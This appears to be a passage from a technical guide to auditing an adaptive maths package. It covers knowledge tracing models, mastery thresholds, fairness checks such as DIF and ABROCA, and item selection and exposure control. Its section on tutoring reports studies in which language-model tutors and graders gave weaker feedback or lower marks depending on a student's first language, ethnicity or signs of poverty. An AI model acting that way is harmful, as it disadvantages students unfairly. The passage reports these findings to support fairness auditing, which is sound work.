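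Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) can learn how skills are related without being given those relationships. For example, it can learn that students who easily find common denominators tend to do well at adding fractions. But the list of numbers it keeps for each student has no separate entry for "has learned to add fractions". It estimates the chance that the student's next answer will be correct, which isn't the same as the chance that the student has learned the skill.

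In the worked example, BKT's mastery estimate of 0.952 corresponds to a 0.87 chance of answering the next question correctly. That chance can never exceed 0.90, because even students who know the skill answer incorrectly 10% of the time. DKT predicts the chance of a correct answer, so a vendor that replaced BKT with DKT and kept the 0.95 threshold could hold back students who had fully learned the skill.

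*One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares six models on four sets of recorded answers. On American middle-school maths data, deep knowledge tracing (DKT) predicted answers much better than Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.57. With a mastery threshold of 0.80, BKT would have moved students on in 89% of cases and DKT in 11%. On data from an Australian university course, where students got most questions right, DKT would have moved everyone on at the same threshold.

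These records can't show which model was right, because nobody knows which students had learned the skills. BKT's 89% is also suspicious, because it moved students on after an average of 1.4 answers. A simulation can show which model is right for simulated students, because their true ability is known. Khalid and colleagues trained three models on 500 simulated students and let each model choose the tasks and decide when to stop. DKT predicted answers slightly more accurately than BKT (71.9% against 70.4%), but it stopped too early in 24% of runs, and in most runs it was still setting tasks at the limit of 30. BKT usually stopped after six to eight tasks, when the best possible was five or six. The simulation had only two skills and four tasks, and a vendor with more data might train a better DKT model. Still, in this simulation, the model that predicted answers more accurately was much worse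 at deciding when to stop.

### Calibration and stability

AUC can't reveal these problems, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every prediction would leave the AUC unchanged, but no student would reach a threshold of 0.80. The developer should therefore also check calibration, or whether students answer correctly as often as the model predicts. When the model gives a probability near 0.80, students should answer correctly about 80% of the time. The developer should check this for each skill, and separately for the first few answers, when the model has the least data on a student.

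Developers can correct poor calibration by rescaling the predictions, but even a perfectly calibrated deep knowledge tracing (DKT) model predicts only the next answer. Meng and colleagues recommend judging a threshold by how many students move on, how much they practice first, and how many of their next five answers are right. All three matter because a very strict threshold lets only the best students move on, which makes their later results look excellent. The vendor has to choose the threshold again whenever it changes the model.

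Developers also need to test whether mastery decisions are stable. They can replay a student's recorded answers with one wrong answer changed to a right one, and the estimate for that skill shouldn't fall. They can also train the model twice from different random starting points and count how many mastery decisions differ. If students often cross the mastery threshold and drop back after the next answer, the software could require them to stay above it for two or three answers in a row.

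### Language models for knowledge tracing

Some developers now skip the specialised model and ask a language model whether the student will get the next question right. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues tested this in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026), using 64,000 answers from an online learning platform. The specialised models were right 72% to 73% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 58.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 66.5%, no better than a baseline that used each question's average success rate. A small Llama model reached 71% after training on student answers.

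Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, also looked at how the estimates changed over time. Their language model made larger errors than deep knowledge tracing (DKT) early in a student's sequence, and sometimes its estimate moved smoothly in the wrong direction. A check that looks only for sudden jumps would miss that movement. Training the language model on student data took nearly 198 hours and didn't correct it.

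These were small or older models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Newer methods still have to pass the same checks. The prompting method in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is again judged on predicting the next answer, which wouldn't show whether its mastery decisions are sound. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutors, sets a more useful standard, that a student's history helps only if it produces a stable estimate that can inform a later teaching decision.

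### Simple or accurate models

BKT's main advantage is that a teacher can check it. If a parent asks why the software moved a child on, the teacher can redo the calculation with a pocket calculator and see, for example, that the guess rate was too low. Estimating BKT's four parameters also takes far less data than training a neural network. In two earlier studies that Khalid and colleagues summarise, simpler methods predicted scores on a later test better than more complex ones. The most accurate model isn't always the fairest. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gap between richer and poorer students in the most accurate of four deep models.

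The case for opaque models is that a clear explanation of a wrong decision doesn't help the student. BKT crudely assumes that a skill is either learned or not, and it ignores what a student's work on one skill reveals about another. Its AUC was close to 0.5, about the level of chance, on two of the four datasets that Meng and colleagues used. Interpretable models may not improve teaching either. The teachers in the study by Khalid and colleagues trusted them more but made no better decisions with them. A vendor with millions of answers could reasonably ask to be judged on results.

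In the maths package, a deep model can choose the next exercise, where better prediction helps directly and mistakes matter less. BKT, or a points rule like the one in ALEKS, should decide mastery, because a teacher may have to explain that decision. If the vendor wants the deep model to decide mastery too, it should first run both methods on the same students and test those students later on questions neither method has seen. The results should show that the deep model moves fewer students on too early without holding more of them back.

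## Auditing for unfairness between groups of students

Groups of students often differ in average maths attainment before they use any software, because they have had different schools, homes and help. A gap in average scores therefore doesn't prove that a test is unfair, and equal averages don't prove that it is fair. An auditor has to find the differences that the software creates or enlarges. In the maths package, these can arise in four places:

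- items, if a question is harder for one group than for equally able students in another;
- ability estimates, if scores run too low for a group or are less precise;
- predictions, if the practice software predicts one group's answers less accurately;
- what students are offered or told, if equally able students get different exercises, explanations or marks.

The package can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth. For example, every item might be fair while the chat tutor gives easier maths to students who make spelling mistakes.

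### Choosing the groups

The auditor should compare students by sex, ethnicity and disability, which discrimination law usually covers, and also by first language and family poverty. Schools in England can use free school meals as a rough measure of poverty. The auditor should also check some combinations of these groups, because a gap that affects girls who are learning English can disappear in the averages for all girls and for all learners of English. The auditor should choose all the comparisons before seeing any results, because even if the system is fair to every group, 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level will produce about one false alarm.

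A year group of 200 may include only two or three blind students, too few for any statistic to show whether the test is fair to them, so someone has to watch them use it. For somewhat larger groups, the developer can pool results from several terms or schools and report the range of gaps consistent with the data.

Reporting only that a gap is "not significant" can mislead. In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, the tutoring charity UPchieve had language models estimate students' maths scores from 66 tutoring transcripts, then compared the estimates with real test scores. The results were about 7% lower for Hispanic students than for White students, and about 15% lower for students who were both Black and Hispanic. Neither gap was significant, and UPchieve concluded that its tests suggested no bias. But the uncertainty ranges were very wide, so the data can't rule out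 a large bias.

Schools also lack some group records. In the largest dataset that Dang and colleagues audited, 71% of students had no record of family poverty. The auditor should report the missing share and check whether students without a record perform differently from the rest. Guessing ethnicity from names would mislabel many students. If a school doesn't want to give the vendor its group records, it can run the vendor's analysis itself and send back only the totals.

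### Items that are harder for one group

"Sam trebles a number, adds 5 and gets 20. What was the number?" tests the same algebra as "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", but a student who is learning English may not know the word "trebles". This can cause differential item functioning (DIF), where students of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly depending on their group.

The Mantel-Haenszel method, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test items, comes from medical statistics. The analyst sorts students into bands with similar test scores, counts right and wrong answers in each band, and combines the bands:

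odds ratio = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

Here A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers from the reference group, C and D are the same counts for the group under study, and N is the number of students in the band. Suppose a band has 100 students whose first language is English, of whom 70% solve the "trebles" item, and 100 learners of English, of whom 55% do. Then AD/N is 70 × 45/200 = 15.75 and BC/N is 30 × 55/200 = 8.25, so the odds ratio is 15.75/8.25 = 1.91. In a weaker band, success rates of 40% and 26% would give about the same ratio.

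ETS, the American testing organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35, which gives −1.52 here. Negative values mean the item is harder for the group under study. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how ETS then sorts items into three categories.

| Category | Size on the ETS scale | Odds ratio at the limit | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 | 1.53 | Preferred |
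| B | Everything between A and C | | If there are too few A items |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1.0 | 1.89 | Only if essential, with a written reason and a second reviewer's agreement |

By a rough calculation, the "trebles" item falls in category C only if about 490 students in each group have answered it. With 200 in each, the same gap puts it in category B. The maths package's calibration trial collects 500 answers per item, of which perhaps 75 come from learners of English. With samples of that size, an item with a true value of −1.0 would reach category B less than half the time.

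Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often misses DIF even when samples are large. This can happen when an item's true value is just past the limit of 1.5 in size. If the true value is −1.52, the estimate will be smaller than 1.5 in size about 42% of the time, even with 5,000 students in each group.

An audit can also flag fair items by mistake. Testing 300 fair items at the 5% significance level would flag about 15 by chance, and *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when about 5% of a test's items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be errors.

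For this reason, people have to review the flagged items. In Zieky's example, a maths test is mostly algebra, so matching students on total score matches them mainly on algebra. A fair geometry item can then show DIF if the groups differ in geometry. On a test for nurses, women may find a question on breast cancer easier than equally able men do, but the question is still fair if every nurse should know the answer. Reviewers of the "trebles" item have to decide whether knowing the word is part of what the item should measure. On an algebra item it isn't, so they should replace it with "multiplies by 3" and try the item again.

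ETS sometimes runs this analysis after students have taken a test but before it reports scores. Reviewers who didn't work on the test, along with people from outside ETS, then examine the category C items, and ETS excludes from scoring any item they think may be unfair. The maths package could do the same between its start-of-term test and the day the school sets its groups.

Item response theory (IRT) can also detect DIF. The developer calibrates the item separately for each group, uses items without DIF to put both results on one scale, and compares the curves. For an item with a discrimination of 1.2, an odds ratio of 1.91 corresponds to a difficulty difference of 0.54. This approach can also show that an item discriminates better in one group than in the other. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss that, because a gap that favours one group among weak students and the other among strong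 students partly cancels out. IRT needs several hundred students in each group.

Neither method can detect a fault that all the items share, because both compare an item with the rest of the test. If every item uses difficult English, English learners get scores that are too low, the analyst matches them with weaker students, and no item stands out.

### DIF in an adaptive test

Matching students is harder with adaptive tests because the analyst can't group them by their number of correct answers. *A Simulation Study of Methods for Assessing Differential Item Functioning* (Thayer, Wingersky and Zwick, 1993) matched simulated students on their expected scores, which a model estimated from their answers. Each student took 25 of 75 items, and the estimated DIF values agreed closely with the true ones.

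Kaptur, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Dependencies in Item-Adaptive CAT Data and Differential Item Functioning Detection*, call a method of this kind impractical because students don't answer every item in the bank. That objection is weak, since software can calculate the expected score from the ability estimate and the item parameters. Their better point is that two students can finish with the same estimate but have had different estimates when they reached the item. Their model groups students by the earlier estimate. In simulations it raised fewer false alarms and found more real DIF than the alternatives, particularly in longer tests that showed the same items to many students.

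Items with DIF also distort the ability estimates used for matching. *Differential item functioning in computerized adaptive testing* (Piromsombat, 2014) simulated 30-item adaptive tests in which 6, 15 or 24 items had DIF. The ability estimates recovered only if those items came early and both their number and the size of the DIF were moderate. When many items had DIF, matching on adaptive estimates was the worst of three ways to find DIF in new items. The developer of the maths package should therefore check for DIF first in the calibration trial, where students answer fixed sets of items, and use the adaptive data for later checks.

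The effects of undetected DIF add up across items. One item like the "trebles" question lowers the average ability estimate of the learners of English who see it by about 0.025, and five such items lower it by about 0.125. With five, a learner of English whose true ability is 0.2 has about a 4 in 10 chance of being placed in the easier course, instead of 3 in 10.

### Ability estimates that run too low

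To find a fault that all the items share, the auditor needs a measure from outside the test, such as a later class test or teachers' marking of written work. The auditor compares how students in different groups with the same package score did on that measure. If learners of English with a package score of 0 do as well on it as other students with a score of 0.2, the package probably underestimated the learners of English. The outside measure mustn't have the same flaw, because two wordy tests would give similar results.

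Among students with the same score, those from a lower-scoring group normally have slightly lower true ability on average. If one group averages 0.5 lower than another, this gap in true ability is about 0.06. Random error causes it, because a high score is more likely to be a lucky one in the lower-scoring group. The auditor should also compare standard errors by group.

### Predictions and ABROCA

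Researchers often audit knowledge tracing models with ABROCA, the area between the ROC curves of two groups of students. A ROC curve plots the share of students' right answers that the model predicted as right against the share of wrong answers that it predicted as right, at every possible threshold for predicting a right answer. ABROCA is 0 if the two groups' curves are identical.

Comparing the two AUCs is simpler but can miss a difference between the curves. If one group's curve is 0.04 higher than the other's over the first half of the graph and 0.04 lower over the second half, the AUCs are equal but ABROCA is 0.04.

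Like AUC, ABROCA depends only on the order of the predictions within each group, so it can't show that a model's predictions are too low for poorer students. The auditor should therefore also check calibration separately for each group.

Chance also inflates ABROCA, because random variation can push two identical curves apart but can't make the area between them negative. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups for which a model had the same AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. A vendor's model could therefore appear biased when it isn't if the test sample is small.

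*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a significance test for ABROCA. The analyst shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA each time, and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. But with 1,000 cases, the test reliably detected only AUC gaps of 0.1 or more. Where one group made up 90% of the data, it often missed a gap of 0.1 even with 2,000 cases. A finding of "no significant bias" from a few hundred answers is therefore very weak evidence that a tool is fair.

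### An audit of four deep models

Dang and colleagues applied these tests to four deep knowledge tracing models: the original DKT; DKVMN, which keeps a separate memory for each concept; SAKT, which uses attention; and AKT, which combines attention with a difficulty value for each question. They used 15.9 million maths answers from 118,971 students on the British platform Eedi, and 166,875 assessment submissions from 19,822 students at the Open University, which teaches mostly adults by distance learning. On Eedi, they measured poverty by eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, a school grant for disadvantaged students.

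| Model | AUC, Eedi | ABROCA for poverty, Eedi | ABROCA for gender, Eedi | ABROCA for gender, Open University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

On Eedi, every model predicted poorer students' answers less well, with an AUC about 2 points lower, and shuffling the labels showed that chance couldn't explain the gap. Gender made almost no difference. At the Open University, the models predicted women's results less well than men's, and three of the four gaps remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Living in a poorer area made no significant difference there. A vendor's audit on data from one country or age group is therefore little evidence of whether its model will be fair in another.

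The results also depended on the score that counted as a right answer. Dang and colleagues set it at 70 or more because 96% of submissions reach the Open University's pass mark of 40. The gender gap was no longer significant when they lowered the threshold to 60, but at 40 it was larger than at 70, and a gap also appeared for students from poorer areas.

Some individual skills had much larger gaps than the overall figures. For AKT, the ABROCA for poverty reached 0.122 on one maths skill, about five times the overall figure. At most 39 of 195 skills had a significant gap.

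On Eedi, AKT's question difficulty values account for both its lead in accuracy and its larger gap between poorer and other students. When the researchers removed them, its AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, the same as for the other models. They conclude that AKT's higher accuracy partly disadvantages poorer students. This probably overstates the harm. AKT's AUC was 4 to 5 points higher than the other models', and its gap was only half a point larger, so it almost certainly predicts poorer students better than the other models do. Removing the difficulty values would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for nearly everyone.

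The researchers also tried two common fixes. Reweighting makes some answers count more in training, so that no combination of group and result dominates. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the student's group from the model's internal state, and trains the main model to make that prediction less accurate. Neither changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 in any run that kept the model accurate. In the one run with a larger change, adversarial training cut AKT's gender gap at the Open University from 0.019 to 0.004, but AKT's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

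At full strength, the second network predicted students' group no better than chance, so the models' internal states held little information about group that it could use. The gap probably comes from something else, such as noisier or scarcer data for some students, which neither repair would fix.

An ABROCA of 0.02 is small, and Dang and colleagues don't claim that it harms students directly. For the maths package, it is more useful to compare the software's decisions across groups. The developer can use the check questions to estimate how often the software moves students on too early or holds them back too long, and report both rates for each group.

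### What students are offered

A selection rule can disadvantage a group even if it never uses group membership. In the study that warned about false alarms, highly discriminating items were more likely to favour White test-takers, and less discriminating ones to favour minority test-takers. If the package's bank has the same pattern, a rule that gives priority to highly discriminating items will keep selecting those that favour White students. The auditor can check by averaging the DIF values of the items each student saw, then comparing the averages between groups.

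The software's starting estimate of a student's ability can also cause unfairness. Suppose the software uses a Bayesian method that starts each student at their group's average, and two groups' averages differ by 0.5. Two students, one from each group, who give identical answers to the same 20 items would get scores about 0.06 apart. The software should start every student from the same point or from the student's own earlier score.

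An item bank with few easy items gives less precise scores to any group with many low-attaining students. Disabled students can have even fewer suitable items. If a screen reader can't describe graphs and diagrams, the software has to skip those items. If the remaining items are typically one standard deviation away from the student's ability, the standard error of a 20-item test rises from 0.37 to 0.44, and the student needs 28 items to bring it back to 0.37. The developer should rerun the simulation for each kind of access, using only the items that work with it.

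Automated tools can find buttons without labels, but they can't detect whether the spoken description of a graph gives away the answer. The developer should therefore ask disabled students to take the whole test with their own equipment, including screen readers, magnifiers and keyboards used without a mouse. Reading a question aloud is fair on an algebra item but would change what a reading test measures. Every part of the package needs to support extra time. Under England's standards, AI products should enforce time limits that students can't bypass, so a teacher must be able to extend the limit for a student who needs it.

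To test whether wording is a barrier for second-language learners, the developer can randomly give students either the original items or versions in plainer English. Suppose 70% of other students and 55% of second-language learners answer the "trebles" item correctly with the original wording, and 71% and 68% do with the plainer wording. Then the original wording caused about 12 points of the 15-point gap. The developer should also recalibrate translated items, because translation can make an item easier or harder.

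### Changing only the student's identity

Testers can check the chat tutor by sending it the same question several times and changing only the student's name, dialect or background. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) did this in *EduFair-Bench* with five language models, each tutoring a simulated student in maths, physics and chemistry. The tutor's instructions described the student as, for example, female or male, native-born or an immigrant, or a native or non-native speaker of English. Another language model checked whether each reply identified the student's mistake, broke the work into steps and withheld the answer.

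The researchers measured gaps on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.28 means that, on questions where the replies differed in quality, one group got the better reply about 64% of the time. First language and immigration produced the largest gaps, up to 0.281 for one model in physics. In maths, the gaps mainly affected how well the tutor broke the problem into steps and gave the student something concrete to do next. Training one model to teach better doubled its first-language gap in maths, from 0.069 to 0.144. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gaps under explicit descriptions, but its gap reached 0.205 when the instructions gave only a name.

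These averages ignore which group did worse, so, like ABROCA, they can't fall below zero and chance inflates them. GPT-5 mini answered only 150 physics questions, few enough that chance alone would give an average gap of about 0.08, close to the 0.10 that the researchers treat as meaningful. The largest gaps are probably real, but many of the smaller ones may be due to chance.

Labels in the instructions seem to affect feedback more than names do. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models the same 600 school essays with different descriptions of the writer. When the student was described as learning English, the comments focused on spelling and grammar, with less about the argument. Students described as Black got more praise and less criticism. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. The maths package should therefore keep ethnicity, first language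 and similar labels out of the tutor's instructions unless a teacher has a reason to include them.

Language models can infer some demographic characteristics from students' writing, so removing demographic labels isn't enough to prevent unfair scoring. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o's scoring errors on essays by non-native English writers were larger when it correctly identified the writers as non-native.

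Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025) includes a test of the maths tutor LiveHint AI by its maker, Carnegie Learning, and university researchers. They changed questions by adding "I am Spanish", rewriting them in Indian English, or adding slang and typing errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch to Spanish, and to simplify its language and explain more when a question contained slang or errors. Some students would welcome this and others would find it insulting, so the company suggests letting students choose their language.

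Marks can also change with signs of a student's wealth. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested eight language models on two versions of the same maths work, one with signs of wealth such as an expensive supermarket and one with signs of a lower income. Each model graded each version 30 times, and the correct mark for both was 67%. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the poorer student's work 10 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo marked it 2 points lower. Five models showed no gap, but only because they gave both versions full marks despite the errors. Testers should check accuracy first, because a model that marks every answer as correct will look fair in this kind of test.

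The two versions must also be identical apart from the cue. In the paper's printed example, the richer student's answer is $23.03 and the poorer student's is $23.0. This may be a misprint, but if the models were given the same text, the missing digit could explain part of the gap.

Testers of the maths package's tutor should also send some messages twice, to measure how much the replies vary when the message is the same. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) uses this variation as the baseline for judging gender gaps in feedback. People who speak a dialect should write the dialect versions of the messages, because language models produced stereotypes or standard Spanish when UPchieve asked them to do it. UPchieve also found that models tended to believe students who said they were bad at maths, so some versions should include such a remark.

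If the tutor gives away the answer in 10% of its replies to one group and 15% to another, the tester needs about 690 replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can generate that many in an afternoon, and teachers who can't see which version they are reading can then mark a sample. Simpler vocabulary may help a student who has just started to learn English, but the maths and the amount of thinking the tutor asks for should stay the same.

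### When definitions of fairness conflict

Even a test without DIF can look unfair when groups differ in average attainment. Suppose the maths package places students in the harder course if their estimated ability is above 0, and students count as belonging there if their true ability is above 0. One group has an average ability of 0 and another has an average of −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.37 for everyone. The table shows what happens to the lower-scoring group under four rules.

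| Rule for the lower-scoring group | Cutoff | Placed in the harder course | Of those who belong, share placed | Of those placed, share who belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff for both groups | 0 | 32% | 85% | 83% |
| Equal chance for students who belong | −0.07 | 34% | 89% | 79% |
| Equally accurate placements | 0.17 | 26% | 76% | 89% |
| Equal share of each group placed | −0.5 | 50% | 98% | 61% |
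| *Comparison: the higher-scoring group* | 0 | 50% | 89% | 89% |

No cutoff gives the lower-scoring group 89% in both of the last two columns. Lowering the cutoff admits more students who belong, but also more who don't. This conflict arises because the groups have different averages and the test scores contain errors. A more precise test reduces the conflict. With a standard error of 0.23, the same cutoff would give the lower-scoring group 90% and 89%, compared with 93% for the other group, but the test would need about 51 items.

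People who support equal shares argue that attainment gaps come from unequal opportunities and that sorting students by attainment preserves them. Their argument is strongest if students learn more in the harder course whatever their starting point, because then the easier course harms whoever is placed there. But if students who aren't ready for the harder course fall behind in it, equal shares would hurt the group the rule is meant to help. In the example, 39% of that group's students in the harder course wouldn't belong there.

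A gap between groups in the share of answers predicted to be right is also weak evidence that the software is at fault. In Dang and colleagues' audit, the models predicted a right answer about 11 percentage points less often for poorer students on Eedi, but those students did get fewer answers right (53%, compared with 60%).

With separate cutoffs, two students with the same score could go to different courses because of their group, which many parents would consider unfair and which discrimination law may forbid. The school should use one cutoff, have teachers review students near it in every group, and publish the last three columns of the table for each group. Because true ability is unknown, the school has to estimate the last two columns from a longer test or later results. If the lower-scoring group still has more students wrongly kept out of the harder course, the school can pay for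 a longer test for students near the cutoff, which helps them without lowering anyone else's chances.

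## Checking how items are selected and what selection costs

A longer test for students near the cutoff only works if the item bank holds enough good questions that those students haven't seen. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) divides a selection rule into three parts, which balance the content, rank the items and limit how often each one appears. A reviewer should check all three, and also check that the software can select items quickly enough when thousands of students answer at once.

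### Requirements beyond information

If the algebra items in the maths package happen to discriminate best, a rule that considers only information could give a student 16 algebra questions and no geometry. The standard error would be small, but the score would measure only algebra. A maths teacher reviewing a paper test would notice the missing geometry. *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* points out that most adaptive systems give subject experts no chance to review a full test. They have to approve rules on topics, question formats and "enemies" instead. Enemies are items that shouldn't appear in the same test, such as "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and the "trebles" item, which ask the same question in different words.

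These rules can be detailed. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* (Fink, König and Frey, 2024) describes a more adaptive version of PISA, the international comparison of 15-year-olds' skills. In this design, each maths test has 24 items, with 5 to 7 from each of four content areas, 7 to 9 for each of three kinds of reasoning, and 4 to 8 that a person has to mark.

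The maths package could require 4 to 6 items each from number, algebra, geometry and statistics. This reduces precision only slightly if every topic has items at every difficulty. If the bank is short of geometry items and five of a student's 20 items have difficulties one standard deviation away from the student's ability, the standard error rises from 0.37 to 0.39.

Students who take the test every term also need new questions each time. If the difficulties of the 300 items follow a bell curve, about 115 are within 0.5 of an average student's ability, but only about 18 are within 0.5 of the ability of a student at θ = 2. One test would use up nearly all of the stronger student's well-matched items. The developer should simulate three tests in a row for the same students, because a simulation of one test won't reveal the shortage.

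Zhuang and colleagues suggest in their survey that the software record a simple, readable reason for each item it selects. An entry might say that the student's estimate was 0.42, that the test still needed a statistics item, that the exposure limit excluded item 212, and that the student got item 87. If the log also stores the version of the item bank and any random numbers used, a reviewer can replay 100 tests and check that the software makes the same choices.

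### Exposure limits and the Sympson-Hetter method

If every student starts at θ = 0 and the rule always takes the most informative item, the whole class gets the same first question. The second question is one of two, depending on the first answer. Students sitting next to each other can then copy, and students who take the test in the morning can tell the afternoon group what was on it. The simplest fix is to pick at random from the ten most informative items. This loses almost no precision at the start, when the estimate of ability is only a guess.

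The Sympson-Hetter method limits exposure throughout the test by adding a random filter between choosing an item and showing it. Suppose a simulation shows that the rule would choose "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" for 40% of students, and the exposure cap is 20%. The developer sets the item's release probability to 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. When the rule chooses the item, the software shows it with that probability and otherwise moves on to the next-best item, which has its own release probability. Out of 10,000 students, the rule chooses the item for about 4,000, and about 2,000 see it.

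The other 2,000 students need a different question. If they all move to an item that the rule already chose for 15% of students, the rule now chooses that item for 35%, so it needs a release probability of 0.57 to stay within the cap. The developer therefore has to keep updating the filters and rerunning the simulation until no item exceeds the cap.

Once the filter holds an item back, the software should ignore that item for the rest of the student's test. If it considers the item again at the next question, the item gets another chance to appear, and its exposure rate could rise from 20% to 30%. A reviewer can find this error by counting how often each item appears in the logs.

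An overall cap on exposure can hide heavy use of an item among students of similar ability. If every student above θ = 1.5 sees an item and nobody else does, its exposure rate is under 7%. Sharpnack and colleagues therefore also track the highest exposure rate within any ability band, and the share of items that appear in fewer than 0.1% of tests. They give 20% as a common overall ceiling for high-stakes tests. The filters enforce a cap only approximately, and S2A3 slightly exceeded its 1% cap in simulation. The method also does little to increase the use of items that the rule rarely chooses.

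### Shadow tests

Choosing items one at a time can make a test's content requirements impossible to meet. Suppose a 20-question test must include at least four questions on statistics and four on geometry. If a student's first 17 questions include three on statistics and one on geometry, the test still needs four more on those topics, but only three questions remain.

Shadow tests prevent this by planning the whole test before each question. According to *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration*, each plan must satisfy all the test's rules, include the items the student has already answered and be as informative as possible at the latest ability estimate. The software shows the student the most informative unanswered item in the plan, updates the ability estimate and plans the test again. The plan is called a shadow test because the student never sees the rest of it.

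For the maths package, the software gives each item a variable x, which is 1 if the item is in the plan and 0 if it isn't. It then solves this problem:

maximise Σ I(θ)x

subject to Σx = 20, 4 ≤ Σx ≤ 6 within each topic, and x = 1 for every item already answered

where I(θ) is the item's information at the current ability estimate. Rules about enemies fit the same form. For the two algebra items above, the two x values must add up to no more than 1.

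No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. Bengs, Brefeld and Kroehne (2018) note in *Adaptive item selection under matroid constraints* that, in the worst case, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the item bank. Typical cases are much faster, and optimisation programs, or solvers, are good enough for live tests, but they can crash. In 2024, a shadow-test package on R-universe, a site that distributes R software, added support for another solver as an alternative to one that sometimes crashed.

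A live system therefore needs a time limit for the solver and a backup. If the solver takes too long, the software can show the next item from the previous shadow test, which already satisfies every rule and includes the question the student has just answered. For the same reason, the software can build new shadow tests less often. *Optimal Reassembly of Shadow Tests in CAT* studied building them at fixed intervals, or only after the ability estimate has moved by a minimum amount, so that a system can serve more students at once.

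### What the limits cost in precision

Lim and Han (2025), in *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, simulated shadow tests of 32 to 48 questions drawn from a bank of 360. Each test stopped when the standard error reached 0.2. When the software always chose the most informative question in the shadow test, tests averaged 33.7 questions, but 35.6% of the bank was never used. If each question needs 500 trial answers, calibrating the 128 unused questions would waste 64,000 answers.

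Their best alternative built two shadow tests at each step that shared no unanswered items, and picked at random from the most informative items. It also saved the most discriminating items for later in the test. It left only 5.0% of the bank unused, and scores were almost as accurate. But this method and two similar ones needed 41 to 43 questions on average, about a quarter more than the plain rule. The true increase is probably larger, because the minimum of 32 questions stopped the plain rule from ending some tests sooner.

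The maths package has a fixed length, so it would lose precision instead. If its items gave a fifth less information on average, the standard error would rise from 0.37 to about 0.42.

The loss of precision also depends on how strict the limit on item use is. In *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems*, von Davier (2026) simulated fixed 40-question tests drawn from 1,000 items. The most informative tests used only about 120 of the items. Strengthening the penalty for overused items made item use about a third less uneven, but the tests gave 27% less information. The same loss would raise the package's standard error to 0.44. The simulated items varied widely in discrimination, so limiting use of the best ones probably reduced information more than it would in a bank of similar items.

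Limits on content and item exposure reduce a test's efficiency most when the item bank is small. Yasuda, Hull and Mae (2024), in *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, simulated nine five-question tests spread over a physics course. Without these limits, the short tests measured students about as efficiently as one long test before the course and another after it. With the limits, they were less efficient, and the researchers recommend a larger bank.

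Developers can also give up some precision to make the test less discouraging. Fink and colleagues suggest choosing items that students have a 62% chance of answering correctly, instead of 50%. In the two-parameter model, this reduces the information by about 6%. On the maths package, students would typically get 12 questions right instead of 10, and the standard error would rise only from 0.37 to 0.38. For a test taken by 11-year-olds, this is a better reason to give up precision than a very strict exposure cap, since a 20% cap is enough to stop a whole class from getting the same questions.

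### Computing work for each choice

Suppose 10,000 students take the test at once and each answers a question every 30 seconds. The software then has to select 333 items a second. If the bank has 10,000 items, far more than the maths package's 300, and the rule averages each item's information over 61 possible abilities, each selection takes 610,000 simple calculations. That is about 200 million calculations a second, or the work of about two processor cores if each can do 100 million. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the developer should replace them with measurements.

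Slow selection rules are harder to run because more requests are in progress at once. The average number in progress equals the number arriving each second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. If we also assume that a language model takes 2 seconds to choose an item, about 667 requests are in progress at any moment. The table compares this with other rules.

| Selection rule | Time per choice | Basis for the time | Requests in progress at 333 a second |
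|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum information, 10,000 items | 0.1 ms | Assumed core speed | 0.03 |
| Information averaged over 61 abilities, 10,000 items | 6 ms | Assumed core speed | 2 |
| Shadow-type planning, 40 of 1,000 items | 28 ms | von Davier | 9 |
| Bayesian rules, five abilities, 150 items | 37–82 ms | Li and colleagues | 12–27 |
| Reinforcement learning, five abilities, 150 items | 64 ms | Li and colleagues | 21 |
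| Language model | 2 s | Assumed | 667 |

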